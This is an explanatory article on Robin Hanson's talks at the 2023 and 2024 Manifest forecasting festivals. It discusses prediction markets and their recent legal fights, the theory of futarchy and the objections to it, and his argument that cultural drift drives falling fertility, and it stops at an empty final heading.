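# Robin Hanson's talks at the Manifest forecasting festival, 2023 and 2024

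## The festival, the speaker and what is on record

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked since 1988 on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In September 2023 and June 2024 he spoke at the first two editions of Manifest, a yearly forecasting festival in Berkeley, California. Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction market website, started the festival. Hanson's sessions covered prediction markets, falling birth rates, university reform and the quarrel between the humanities and the sciences. Only one session has a traceable recording. The others are documented in a detailed programme from 2024 and a few short accounts by attendees.

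### How a price becomes a forecast

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the candidate's chances at 40% values the contract at 40 cents, its average payout, and so expects to gain ten cents on each one bought. Someone who puts the chances at 20% values it at 20 cents and expects to gain ten cents on each one sold. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until neither side wants to put in more money. A price that settles at 30 cents therefore amounts to a forecast that the candidate has about a 30% chance of winning.

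The word "about" allows for several kinds of error. Traders pay fees and forgo interest while their money sits in a contract, so small errors may not be worth correcting. A market with few traders can be badly wrong. One user, commenting on Manifold's *"Prediction Markets in Journalism" with Dylan Matthews and Scott Alexander*, a discussion page for a talk at the 2023 festival, described a market about the effect of a government shutdown on share prices that still stood at 46% after everyone could know the outcome. Errors can also be expensive to correct when probabilities are very low. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023) from a dating site where Manifold's users bet on which couples would last. A tiny stake could raise a couple's odds to 3%, but pushing them back down to 2% cost far more.

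Manifold Markets says that its forecasts fall, on average, within four percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so testing this claim requires many events. For example, about 30% of the events that traders priced near 30% should have happened. At the time of the first two festivals, Manifold's users traded in a play currency called mana. Its larger rivals Kalshi and Polymarket, which also sent people to Manifest, used real money.

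### Hanson's career

Hanson came to economics from physics and computing. He took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and has a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. According to his own biography, George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he was the first to write in detail about creating and subsidising markets to get better estimates on important questions. (Subsidising a market means putting in money so that informed traders have something to win.) The biography also lists him as a principal architect of the first internal corporate markets, at Xanadu in 1990, and of the first on the web, the Foresight Exchange, in 1994. From 2001 to 2003 he worked on the Policy Analysis Market for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and from 2010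 to 2015 on two forecasting projects for IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence services. Under futarchy, a form of government he proposed, people would vote on goals and use such markets to choose policies. He has written two books, *The Age of Em* (2016), about a society of emulated brains, and *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), with Kevin Simler, about hidden motives. He also coined the phrase "the Great Filter" for whatever keeps dead matter from turning into civilizations that spread through space. He is still interested in prediction markets. *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting*, a conversation published by Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson (2026), starts with a new Minnesota law that makes prediction markets a crime and moves on to his case for using markets to guide company and government decisions.

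### The first two festivals

The first Manifest ran from Friday afternoon, 22 September 2023, to the night of Sunday the 24th. About 250 people came to Lighthaven, a former hotel on Telegraph Avenue that the organisation Lightcone had recently bought and refitted, with outdoor spaces and small rooms meant for conversation. Astral Codex Ten reported that on the day the festival opened, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main US regulator of prediction markets, turned down Kalshi's request to offer contracts on elections. Alexander described election betting as the core of the business, so the question of how prediction markets might spread beyond a few hobbyists came up throughout the weekend. Hanson's answer drew on a comparison with the early steam engine.

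The second festival, held at the same place from 7 to 9 June 2024, was more than twice as large and much looser. In *Manifesting Manifest*, Weinberg (2024), one of its three organisers, put attendance at six hundred and recalled that it was hard to say what the event was about. The team had settled on "predictions, markets, and mechanisms", which covered talks on genomics and discount rates. Weinberg was not sure that it covered Hanson arguing with the philosopher Agnes Callard about humanist and scientific culture. The programme also included yoga, poker, wrestling, a Catholic Mass and many rounds of a party game about lying.

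Seliger's *Manifest, the Manifold Markets nerd festival* quotes Hanson calling the 2024 festival "probably my most pleasant event of the last year, since last year's Manifest". A Guardian report on the guest list was less friendly, calling him a "misogynistic George Mason University economist". In Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), the attendee Theo Jaffee objected to the report, arguing that it used this label in place of any account of Hanson's work. Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2025* (2025) again lists Hanson among the notable guests, and *Come to Manifest 2026* announced another edition for June 2026.

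### The sessions

There is little on record for 2023. The festival's website, Manifold's *Manifest* (2023), listed Hanson first among its special guests. A sample day that the organisers published in advance included a "Fireside chat with Robin Hanson" from eleven to twelve, just after the opening session. The sample day was promotional. The organisers promised a final schedule later, and Manifold's *Manifest 2023* (2023) warned that times and topics might change even for confirmed speakers. Alexander reports that Hanson made his remarks on steam engines at the festival but doesn't say in which session. They may well come from the fireside chat, but nothing on record confirms this.

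The 2024 record is much better because Manifold's *Manifest Schedule* gives times, hosts and, for most sessions, a room and an abstract. It lists Hanson for five talks and conversations.

| Day and time | Session | With | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 8 June, 10:00–11:00 | The Two Cultures | Agnes Callard | Rat Park |
| Saturday 8 June, 15:00–16:00 | Futarchy and Conditional Markets | Kelvin Santos, Austin Chen | no room given |
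| Saturday 8 June, 16:00–17:00 | Cultural Drift | – | Rat Park |
| Sunday 9 June, 10:00–11:00 | Reforming Academia Via Reputation Futures | – | Walled Garden |
| Sunday 9 June, 14:00–15:30 | Live Manifold Podcast Recording | Steve Hsu | Bayes Attic |

"The Two Cultures" and "Cultural Drift" had a prominent stage at Rat Park, where the organisers also held the kickoff and the closing ceremony. Cultural drift is Hanson's term for changes in shared values that selection no longer corrects. The session on academia was smaller. Hanson was to speak for under fifteen minutes about betting on how scholars' work will be judged later, and the audience was to bring rival proposals. Chen, who shared the futarchy session with Hanson, co-founded Manifold Markets. The session's title refers to conditional markets, which cancel all trades unless a stated condition comes true.

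A sixth entry in the programme names Hanson as one of four hosts of "Church", a half-hour item with the description "Have you ever held space in your hands? Have you ever felt small?" It is listed under Sunday but labelled Monday, when the festival was over. Every item from 5 PM onwards is labelled one day late, probably because the scheduling software used Greenwich time, by which it was already the next day.

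Other speakers also discussed some of Hanson's ideas. Evan Miyazono presented a way of funding public goods after the fact as a kind of generalisation of futarchy. Ross Rheingans-Yoo used a dispute between Hanson and Alexander over health care to illustrate a statistical fallacy, in a session that overlapped with Hanson's own on academia. Daniel Filan spoke on making AI companies pay punitive damages for accidents that come close to catastrophe, drawing partly on Hanson's proposal "Foom Liability" (foom is when one AI system rises very quickly to overwhelming power).

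That was the closest Hanson's scheduled sessions came to AI catastrophe, apart from the podcast recording. The programme has no session by him devoted to AI doom, ems (computer copies of particular human brains) or grabby aliens (his name for civilizations that expand fast and keep others from arising). This is surprising given his press coverage. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* has more than twenty entries on AI risk for the first eight months of 2023 alone, most of them from April and May.

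### Plans, recollections and recordings

The programme shows what the organisers planned, which was not always what happened. At nine on the Saturday morning, James Bailey hosted an informal discussion of research on prediction markets. The programme does not list Hanson for this session, but Bailey's post *Woodstock for Nerds*, on Economist Writing Every Day, describes him arriving and taking it over because everyone wanted to ask him questions, which evidently pleased Bailey. That post is the only record of Hanson's part in the session. The omission from the programme matters because the conversation turned to why demand for prediction markets is so low, which bears on Hanson's argument about steam engines.

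The abstracts are a little more informative than a bare listing, since Hanson seems to have written at least one of them. The abstract for "Reforming Academia" starts with what "Hanson will" do and then switches to "my prior now-rejected ideas", as if someone had changed his paragraph to the third person and missed a word. That makes it good evidence of what he meant to argue, though he may have argued something different once the audience joined in.

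Attendees' reports can confirm that a session took place and record some of its content, but each depends on one listener's interests and memory. Alexander's account of 2023 appeared five weeks after the festival and paraphrases Hanson throughout, so a reader cannot tell whether the image of a stallholder in a bazaar crying "Steam engines for sale!" was Hanson's or Alexander's. *Woodstock for Nerds* summarises the hour on cultural drift in a single sentence. Seven other items in the programme overlapped with that talk, so no one person could have covered the whole weekend. Hanson's papers and blog posts treat most of the same subjects at greater length and are the best guide to his reasoning, but they cannot establish that he made a given remark in Berkeley.

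A recording would settle such doubts, and the organisers made recordings. They posted discussion pages for talks from 2023. Accrue's *Manifest Conference*, an index of the festival account's posts on Manifold's site, lists five of these pages, including ones for James Grugett on how prediction markets will save the world and Pratik Chougule on the regulation of political betting, but none for Hanson. Searches found no video of his 2023 session or of "The Two Cultures". A less complete search found no recording of "Futarchy and Conditional Markets", "Cultural Drift" or "Reforming Academia". Weinberg mentions videographers at the 2024 festival, so footage of some of these sessions may exist.

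The exception is the interview with Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who has founded several companies. Hsu's podcast is also called Manifold but is unrelated to Manifold Markets. It published the session on 15 August 2024 as episode 66, Manifold's *Robin Hanson* (2024), whose full title is "Robin Hanson: Prediction Markets, the Future of Civilization, and Polymathy". The public recording lasts 81 minutes and was made before an audience at the festival.

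The programme had promised prediction markets, AI, culture "and more". Going by the chapter times on Manifold's episode page, the largest share of the conversation, about 30 minutes, was about Hanson himself: his education, his move from physics and AI into social science, and life as a polymath. Cultural drift and fertility took 20 minutes between them, the future of AI and the question of whether we live in a simulation took 10, and prediction markets, the festival's main subject, took about 7. The last 11 minutes went to audience questions, which could have been on any subject. Chapter titles are a rough guide, since a conversation can return to an earlier subject.

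## Prediction markets and futarchy: reports, theory and trials

Astral Codex Ten reported that at the 2023 festival Hanson compared prediction markets to steam engines to explain why the markets had stayed a hobby. People had known about steam engines since ancient Greece, but the engines did not catch on until the Industrial Revolution. Someone with a working engine still had to find a job that the engines of the day could do cheaply enough, learn that trade thoroughly, build an engine to suit it, and package it so that it was easy to buy and use. For steam, that job was pumping water out of coal mines. Hanson was less sure what it would be for prediction markets, but he suggested hiring.

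### A market for hiring

A company would buy the product and give it to its hiring managers at the start of a hiring round. The managers would predict which candidates would have good evaluations, or a promotion, after a fixed time in the job. The company could look at the forecasts when choosing whom to hire. After that time, it would check the personnel files and settle the bets.

It was still unclear who should take part, what training they would need and what exactly should count as a correct prediction. Hanson thought that answering such questions for one customer, and improving the product before selling it to the next, would make prediction markets ready for wide use.

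Parts of Hanson's hiring product look difficult to run. A manager who has bet on a candidate may later write that candidate's evaluation, and the bet gives the manager a reason to be generous. Most hiring rounds would have only a few traders. A company also evaluates only the people it hires, so it would have to cancel the bets on everyone else. This makes the product a set of conditional markets, with all their problems of interpretation. It may have a precedent. Notes to the podcast Crazy Wisdom, on which Hanson discussed futarchy, mention a company run by Jeffrey Wernick in the 1980s that used prediction markets for hiring and product decisions.

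### Low demand and a boom

According to James Bailey's account on Economist Writing Every Day, Hanson in June 2024 called the low demand for prediction markets the biggest current question for the field, and asked what types of demand exist and which is most likely to scale. Manifold's programme for the festival also included a talk by Javier Prieto on a similar concern, called "Forecasting has not taken off. What should we do about it?"

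Trading then grew sharply. According to figures from the venture firm a16z crypto in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), traders paid $22.7 billion for contracts in October 2026, more than the $20.9 billion they paid in all of 2025. The $123.6 billion in the headline counts each contract at its full payout. Traders therefore paid an average of about 18 cents per dollar of potential payout, so a lot of the money seems to have gone on long shots.

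Many of those long shots were probably sports bets. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, put Kalshi's trading at nearly $5 billion over one September weekend. Combination bets, which pay out only if every predicted result happens, made up 61% of it. Elections attract much less trading. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion of trading on the midterms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

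The best evidence on who else uses the prices comes from an article in Asterisk (2026), whose author built Google's current internal prediction market. Sports account for roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's. *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* identifies 6,797 potentially useful markets among about 194,000 from January 2024 to March 2026. Monthly trading in these peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and has since fallen to about $466 million. Their accuracy has not improved since early 2025. The choice of which markets count as useful is one person's judgement, but only a very different definition would show rapid growth in trading.

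Some demand comes from people with decisions to make. Examples in the same analysis are energy traders and shipping companies during the 2026 Iran war, who could follow the odds in the mainstream press. But Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, launched in 2021, drew an average of $8,000 each, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them.

The boom therefore answers Hanson's question for gamblers, since sport is a paying use, but hardly at all for decision makers. The coal mine matters in his comparison because it led to engines that could do other work, and sports money has not yet led to other uses of prediction markets. The *Asterisk* author thinks it still might, and points out that Google filled its 2005 internal market with entertaining questions to get staff to join.

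Hanson's own explanation is that most people run markets on the wrong questions. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he argues that information is mainly valuable when it informs a specific decision, whereas newcomers to the field want to bet on whatever the media are discussing. His pitches for markets on decisions usually put them off. Organisations have been reluctant too, because their decision making is "usually quite political". This seems right, if incomplete, since an executive who pays for such a market also gives up some discretion.

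### The states push back

The boom has also brought legal trouble. The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, was the obstacle in 2023, but it now sides with the industry and the opposition comes from the states. Kalshi says that its sports contracts are swaps, which are federally supervised financial contracts, and that state gambling laws therefore don't apply. CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reported in August 2026 that an appeals court had sided with Nevada and called the trading gambling. In September a second appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled on similar cases from Ohio and Tennessee in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). Tupikova (2026) explains the unanimous decision in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*. The judges held that the contracts are not swaps and that federal law would not shield them even if they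 were.

Utah went further and charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies in late October, a day after the Commission sued the state to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, writes that three federal appeals courts have divided on the issue and expects the Supreme Court to intervene soon. By 25 November Utah had moved to dismiss its charges, according to Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*.

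Hanson anticipated a version of this in his main paper on futarchy, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007). He wrote that governments had banned almost every kind of financial contract as gambling or usury until someone won an exception for a higher purpose. Life insurance, for example, was illegal in the Low Countries in 1570. He hoped that markets for gathering information would one day win an exception too, but that case is harder to make for an industry that depends on football betting for its income.

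### How futarchy would work

Hanson begins the paper by complaining that democracies often adopt policies that experts know to be bad. Speculators, unlike voters, lose money when they are wrong, and he cites evidence that their prices are hard to beat. Betting markets came closer than national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 596 comparisons come from a handful of elections, and if the printer markets were only as good as the official forecasts, they would still win at least six times out of eight about one time in seven. The evidence is also about how well markets forecast, while futarchy depends on whether they lead to good decisions.

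Under futarchy, elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson calls the measure GDP+. In its simplest form, it is a long-run average of the square root of each period's GDP, weighted a few percent less for each year into the future. Because of the square root, an extra billion in GDP counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness to the measure.

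Suppose someone proposes a new policy, N, to replace the status quo, Q. Welfare, W, is on a scale from 0 to 1. In one market, people trade contracts that will pay $W, and the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money if N does not become law. The price is an estimate of E[W|N], the average welfare that traders expect if N passes. A second market cancels its trades if N passes, so its price is an estimate of E[W|Q].

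Say the prices are 52 cents and 50 cents. Someone who buys in the first market at 52 cents gets the money back if the policy fails. If it passes, the buyer makes three cents if welfare turns out to be 0.55 and loses three if it is 0.49. Trades are cancelled when the policy fails so that traders in this market can ignore that possibility.

Under the basic rule, a policy becomes law at once when the first price is clearly above the second. Hanson suggests that "clearly" could mean a gap of at least twice the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell, in each of two consecutive weeks. A proposal might cost $100,000 to submit, and its author would get ten times that back if it passed. Courts could still strike down policies that violate a bill of rights. *Futarchy*, a shorter statement of the idea, describes the system as ideologically neutral, since it could lead to extreme socialism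 or a minimal state depending on what voters want and what speculators think will work.

Hanson would start with companies, where the share price already measures success. In one market, people would trade shares on condition that the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and in another, on condition that the chief executive stays. In a January 2014 conversation, according to Open Philanthropy's notes, he guessed that setting up such markets for the Fortune 500 would cost about $1 million.

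### When conditional prices mislead

The main objection to futarchy is easiest to see in this corporate version. Suppose a firm is worth 100 in good times and 60 in bad, and replacing its chief executive would add 5 in either case. The board, unlike the traders, knows which times are coming, and it replaces the chief executive only in bad times.

Traders who understand this will pay 65 in the market that counts only if the chief is replaced, because a replacement means that times are bad. They will pay 100 in the market that counts only if the chief stays. Anyone who followed these prices would keep the chief, which would be the wrong decision every time. If good and bad times are equally likely, the correct comparison is 85 with a new chief against 80 with the old one.

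Even when traders make no mistake, their prices show what a firm is worth if the board replaces its chief executive, which isn't the same as the effect of replacing them. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) makes this its main objection to futarchy and compares it to a problem in medical statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so vitamin D pills may do very little. Similarly, if traders had heard rumours that Tesla's chair wanted to ruin Elon Musk, news that she had fired him would make the rumours more credible. The share price could fall even if Musk's replacement was a better manager.

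Hanson had discussed the problem in 2007, using a chief executive as his example, and he has proposed several remedies. The simplest is to let insiders trade. If people who know what the board knows can bet, the prices in the example move to 65 against 60 in bad times and 105 against 100 in good times, and both pairs indicate the right decision. But in good times everyone knows the chief will stay, so bets on a replacement will almost certainly be cancelled and there is little reason to make them. The big platforms are also moving to ban insider trading. Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, reports Hanson's view that trading by insiders is the whole point.

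Another remedy is to make some decisions at random, since a random decision reveals nothing about the times. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept, because skipping a good change now and then does less harm than making a bad one. A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the decision being random, and in the example they would. If the board draws lots and keeps one in twenty of the chiefs it meant to replace, the price for keeping the chief only drops from 100 to about 98, still far above 65. If the bets count only when the chief survives by lot, the price is 60, correctly below 65. But then traders are betting on something that happens one time in forty, and few will put much effort into it.

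### Putting the market in charge

Hanson's remaining remedy is to base the decision on the prices alone, at a moment announced in advance. The board's private knowledge then has no influence, and traders would pay 85 and 80. Dynomight argues that this does not work in general and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other.

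Coin B is the better bet even though coin A is the better choice. If traders learn before the market closes that coin B is a tails coin, its price collapses and its buyers get their money back. If they learn that it is a heads coin, its buyers win.

Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market, revealing the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to Dynomight, quoted in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), traders bid coin B far above coin A, as predicted, but after the reveal the prices were right by the close. Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version in which each day there is a one-in-thirty chance that the market closes immediately and a one-in-thirty chance that coin B's nature is revealed.

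A fair price, p, for coin B in this version is easy to work out. Half the time the market closes first, and the contract is worth 59 cents. The other half, there is a 59% chance of winning $1 and a 41% chance of getting p back. So

p = ½(0.59) + ½(0.59 + 0.41p),

which gives about 74 cents. Coin A stays at 60 cents, so when the market closes early it picks the wrong coin. Here that costs one percentage point. But the same sum gives a price of 62 cents for a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads, which would also beat coin A.

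Hanson accepts that prices in both versions are badly biased. He says the bias always arises because information arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. His solution for the harder version is to hold a separate market just before each possible moment of decision, with the options of coin A, coin B, or waiting.

That solves the problem with the coins. Whether the flaw is "fundamental" or "minor" then depends on how often real organisations can arrange their decisions this way. A central bank that sets interest rates on fixed dates probably can, but a board in a crisis, with news arriving hourly, probably can't. The 2007 paper uses a central bank as an example. Dynomight would still treat conditional markets as one thing to consider, like any other non-experimental statistics.

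### Manipulation

If market prices determine policy, people will try to influence policy by manipulating prices. Hanson answers that other traders can profit by pushing a manipulated price back. The more money manipulators bring, the more others can earn by studying the question. He cites laboratory experiments in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate. This correction depends on other traders having enough money and knowing roughly what the manipulators want.

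It also assumes that the proposal is honest. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post about organisations that use futarchy to raise the value of a crypto token, describes ways to write a proposal so that the token trades higher if the proposal passes, without adding matching value for holders. The post concludes that such a system still needs human reviewers. This is a concession, because someone has to choose the reviewers.

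### Trials

An early real-money case was the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run for research. In 1996, its prices could be combined to estimate how each possible Republican nominee would do against Bill Clinton, though the estimates did not decide the nomination. According to Hanson's paper, some other candidate always had a higher expected vote than Bob Dole, the eventual nominee. Dole lost, but this doesn't show that another nominee would have done better, because no one else got to run. The estimates may also have had the usual bias, since if Republicans had picked another candidate, it might have been because that candidate had turned out to be unusually popular.

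*From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) gets a similar estimate from ordinary markets. If the chance that a candidate drops out rises by 20 points and the party's chance of winning rises by 2, then dropping out seems to raise the party's chance by 10 points. The post estimates that keeping their candidate Platner lowers the Democrats' chance by about that much. According to the post, the method fails if the same news also changed the party's prospects directly, and Hanson's conditional markets would avoid having to infer the two prices from one.

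Most trials in which prices help determine the decision are in crypto, where token holders vote on how to run organisations known as DAOs. According to Manifold's programme, Hanson's 2024 session on futarchy was to discuss how conditional markets could improve the governance of "autonomous organizations". Five months later, in the crypto conference talk *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy*, kas.eth and Hanson (2024) still listed basic questions as open, including how to fit futarchy into existing systems of governance. The notes to Crazy Wisdom also mention DAOs and a government agency in India that has quietly adopted the idea.

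A list of adopters shows that the mechanism can run, but not that it leads to good decisions. Showing that would require comparing many decisions made by markets with similar ones made in the usual way, ideally with decisions assigned to each method at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says that theory can only go so far and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments soon.

### Reputation futures

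The abstract for Hanson's 2024 session on academia, in Manifold's programme, mentions earlier ideas for using prediction markets that he had since rejected, but does not say which. One candidate is the proposal in his 1995 article "Could Gambling Save Science?" to let people bet on disputed scientific questions. He had clearly not given up on markets, since the session was about reputation futures, which are also bets. They would require someone to record a later verdict on scholars or their work, but not to settle a scientific dispute. But the verdict might take decades, and few people want to lock up money for that long. His futarchy paper partly addresses this problem by proposing that long-running bets be made in shares of an index fund instead of cash, so that the stake can keep growing.

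## Cultural drift and the debate with Agnes Callard

On the Saturday afternoon of the 2024 festival, straight after the session on futarchy, Hanson spoke about a problem he thinks threatens modern civilization as a whole. According to the abstract in Manifold's programme, diversity and natural selection once kept cultures on track and made them reliable sources of wisdom, but both forces are now far weaker and modern culture has started to "drift off the rails".

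Like the Hsu interview, this talk was recorded. It lasted 30 minutes, with questions afterwards. A viewer's post, *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, links to the recording and quotes from it. Hanson told the audience that "there's going to be hell to pay" and that the problem scared him.

### How a culture drifts

Hanson starts from the idea, popularised by the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to copying one another. Useful habits spread, and groups with harmful ones shrink. This is natural selection acting on behaviour, and like any steering process it can fail. In *Our Big Oops*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares it to driving a car, which leaves the road if it goes too fast, the road bends too sharply or the driver reacts too slowly.

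He gave the fullest version in a later interview, Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. In 1700, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of perhaps a thousand people each. They lived close to starvation, so a village that adopted a harmful marriage custom would soon lose out to its neighbours through famine, disease or war. The world changed slowly, doubling in size about every thousand years, and they tried to change as little as possible.

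Nation states then merged these cultures into a hundred or two, often by force, and in the last century the world's elites converged on a single one. Because of wealth and peace, cultures now hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in under twenty years, so norms have to adjust about fifty times as fast. Since about 1900, people have also been changing culture on purpose. Hanson particularly blames youth movements, which arose once high schools had gathered teenagers together. He doesn't think these movements choose their causes based on what would help a society last.

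Hanson's figures are rough. He mentions Christianity as a possible exception to his count for 1700, and it is a big one because churches set the marriage rules for most of Europe. But even if his count is a hundred times too high, the world has lost a great deal of cultural variety.

What he means by "drift" is less clear. In April 2024, discussing his Quillette essay "Beware Cultural Drift" on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he used the word for any change except change that selection favoured and change that follows an evolved response, such as behaving differently in a crowd. In *Our Big Oops*, however, drift includes a return to the habits of foragers, with more travel, leisure and democracy and less war, religion and fertility, even though that looks a lot like an evolved response to plenty.

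### Firms and species

Hanson argues that cultural evolution can be broken even though modern societies innovate faster than any before them, because selection within a culture differs from selection between cultures. People can try a new tool or way of running a shop, and others can copy it if it works, but a person can't try out a new norm alone if everyone else punishes the attempt. Hanson's example is organ donation (he presumably means paid donation), which he says only Iran allows. Other countries might copy Iran's system if it worked very well, but no individual elsewhere can run the experiment.

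He compares such norms to the features that define a species. Animals can mate only if they have certain features in common, so those features can't vary much within the species. These features evolve when some species survive and others die out. Hanson says more of today's life descends from species in small, broken-up habitats such as reefs, rivers and rainforests than from species in large habitats. Small habitats are worse for innovation within a species but hold many more species, so he concludes that selection between species matters more than innovation within them.

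Hanson also compares cultures to companies. A firm's rules on paperwork bind all its staff, and bad rules disappear mainly when the firm does. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that most innovation in industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones. Firms' cultures also tend to decay, although managers would make a fortune by preventing it and can fire almost anyone, which gives them far more power than anyone has over a civilization's culture. Rutt, who had turned two companies around, guessed that about a third of turnaround attempts succeed, and Hanson doubted that the rate was that high.

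Both comparisons make the argument plausible, but neither shows how strong the effect is. When the *Nothing Human* interviewer asked whether selection between species mattered 20% more or ten times more, Hanson called the difference "substantial" and said he would have to go back to the papers. Industries with many small firms may innovate more because their firms face more competition, whatever happens to their cultures.

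Hanson had narrowed the claim four weeks before the festival, in his Overcoming Bias post *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*. Copying works well when people can see results, as when fishermen imitate whoever catches the most fish. He expects serious trouble only where nobody can tell which habits lead to success, groups punish people who deviate, the norms keep changing anyway, and reason does not guide the changes. Norms about family life fit this description better than most.

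### Falling fertility

Hanson came to the idea of cultural drift by thinking about falling birth rates. He noticed that in standard models of economic growth, innovation stops if population keeps falling, and he began to ask why people were having fewer children. He found about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and the belief that children need a lot of their parents' attention. He was puzzled that so many trends pushed in the same direction. In the 2024 talk he presented falling fertility as a sign that the world's main culture was becoming less adaptive. *Our Big Oops* adds other possible signs, including drug addiction, mental illness and overspending on medicine.

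Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by the same interviewer, cites United Nations projections that world population will peak around 2080 and then slowly decline. A culture whose members do not replace themselves is maladaptive almost by definition, so low fertility is good evidence for Hanson's claim of maladaptation. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. Birth rates could have fallen because selection between cultures weakened or because children became expensive, and a single worldwide trend cannot show which. The other signs are weaker still, since it isn't clear that a society that overspends on medicine will have fewer descendants.

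A reader of *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* argued that birth rates have fallen for economic reasons. Women can now earn as much as men, while domestic work has not become more valuable to match. Children bring in less money, and fewer of them die. The reader added that Japan did not cut its birth rate to copy Western values. A partial answer in Hanson's interview is that economic pressures act through norms, which can differ between groups. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) live in rich countries and still have large families.

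Those groups also keep many of their members out of the careers that make children costly, so economics may explain part of the difference. But even if wages started the decline, much of Hanson's worry remains, because he can still ask what will end it. If price changes made the norms of 1700 unsuitable, strong selection would favour cultures that adjusted. The reader answered that people who defy low-fertility norms will produce more of the next generation. Hanson agrees but expects this to take centuries.

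His forecast for those centuries is the weakest part of the argument. He assumes that innovation is roughly proportional to economic activity. In an economy that doubles every twenty years, the latest twenty years account for about half of everything people have ever produced, so technology improves quickly. In a shrinking economy, each decade adds less to the total than the one before. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson expects innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years, followed by a decline like Rome's.

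The essay points out that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, says his results "are not a forecast". It also quotes Robert Boyd, a leading researcher on cultural evolution, who thinks that science now depends more on specialised institutions than on the number of people. Boyd says that ten billion is a lot of people and that he would worry more at 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the economics literature, but he accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep growth going. He has since written on Overcoming Bias that he is "a bit more optimistic" about drift if such AI arrives in time. His earlier doubts that it would do so already look too pessimistic.

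### The ship and the lifeboats

On Economist Writing Every Day, James Bailey summarized the talk by comparing world culture to a ship that falling fertility will eventually wreck, so people must change its course or escape in lifeboats. Hanson used the same image in the *Nothing Human* interview. He said that turning the ship means reaching the bridge and fighting everyone else for the wheel, and that the lifeboats may be full or the people in them may refuse to take anyone else.

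A lifeboat is a community with many children and norms of its own, insular enough to pass those norms on. Hanson says he has known plenty of strange groups, but their strangeness rarely lasted. They took up something new every decade, and their children went to college and joined other groups. The Amish do better because they limit contact with outsiders. They use horses and buggies to keep people close to home.

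Very few of the cults founded in recent centuries have managed this, so Hanson suggests the world may need ten or a hundred times as many attempts, perhaps with subsidies. He admits that hardly anyone would support paying for cults.

There are about 400,000 Amish, and Hanson says they have doubled every twenty years for more than a century. At that rate, there would be about 410 million in two hundred years and 13 billion in three hundred, so his estimate that they need "a couple" of centuries to dominate the world is a little short. The assumption that the rate will stay the same is more doubtful. The interviewer argued that insular groups constantly lose members to the society around them, and that these defectors could supply low-fertility cities with people indefinitely. Hanson replied that defectors join modern civilization only while there is a large one to join.

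The existing lifeboats also don't carry open intellectual inquiry, which is what Hanson most wants to save. He imagined a foundation scattering USB drives around the planet with music and the Library of Congress on them, but the new dominant culture might treat them as satanic and destroy them. He thought hiding working computers would be better, because they would give whoever found them a practical advantage and a reason to keep the rest.

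Hanson's suggestions for correcting cultural drift include letting markets run things that norms now control. The most extreme is for-profit orphanages that would raise children and could sell them at 18. He acknowledged that this would be illegal because it would count as slavery, and that most people hate the idea, but said it belonged on a list of possible solutions. The proposal shows how little being adaptive has to do with being good, since such a system might raise the birth rate and still be monstrous.

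### Adaptive for whom?

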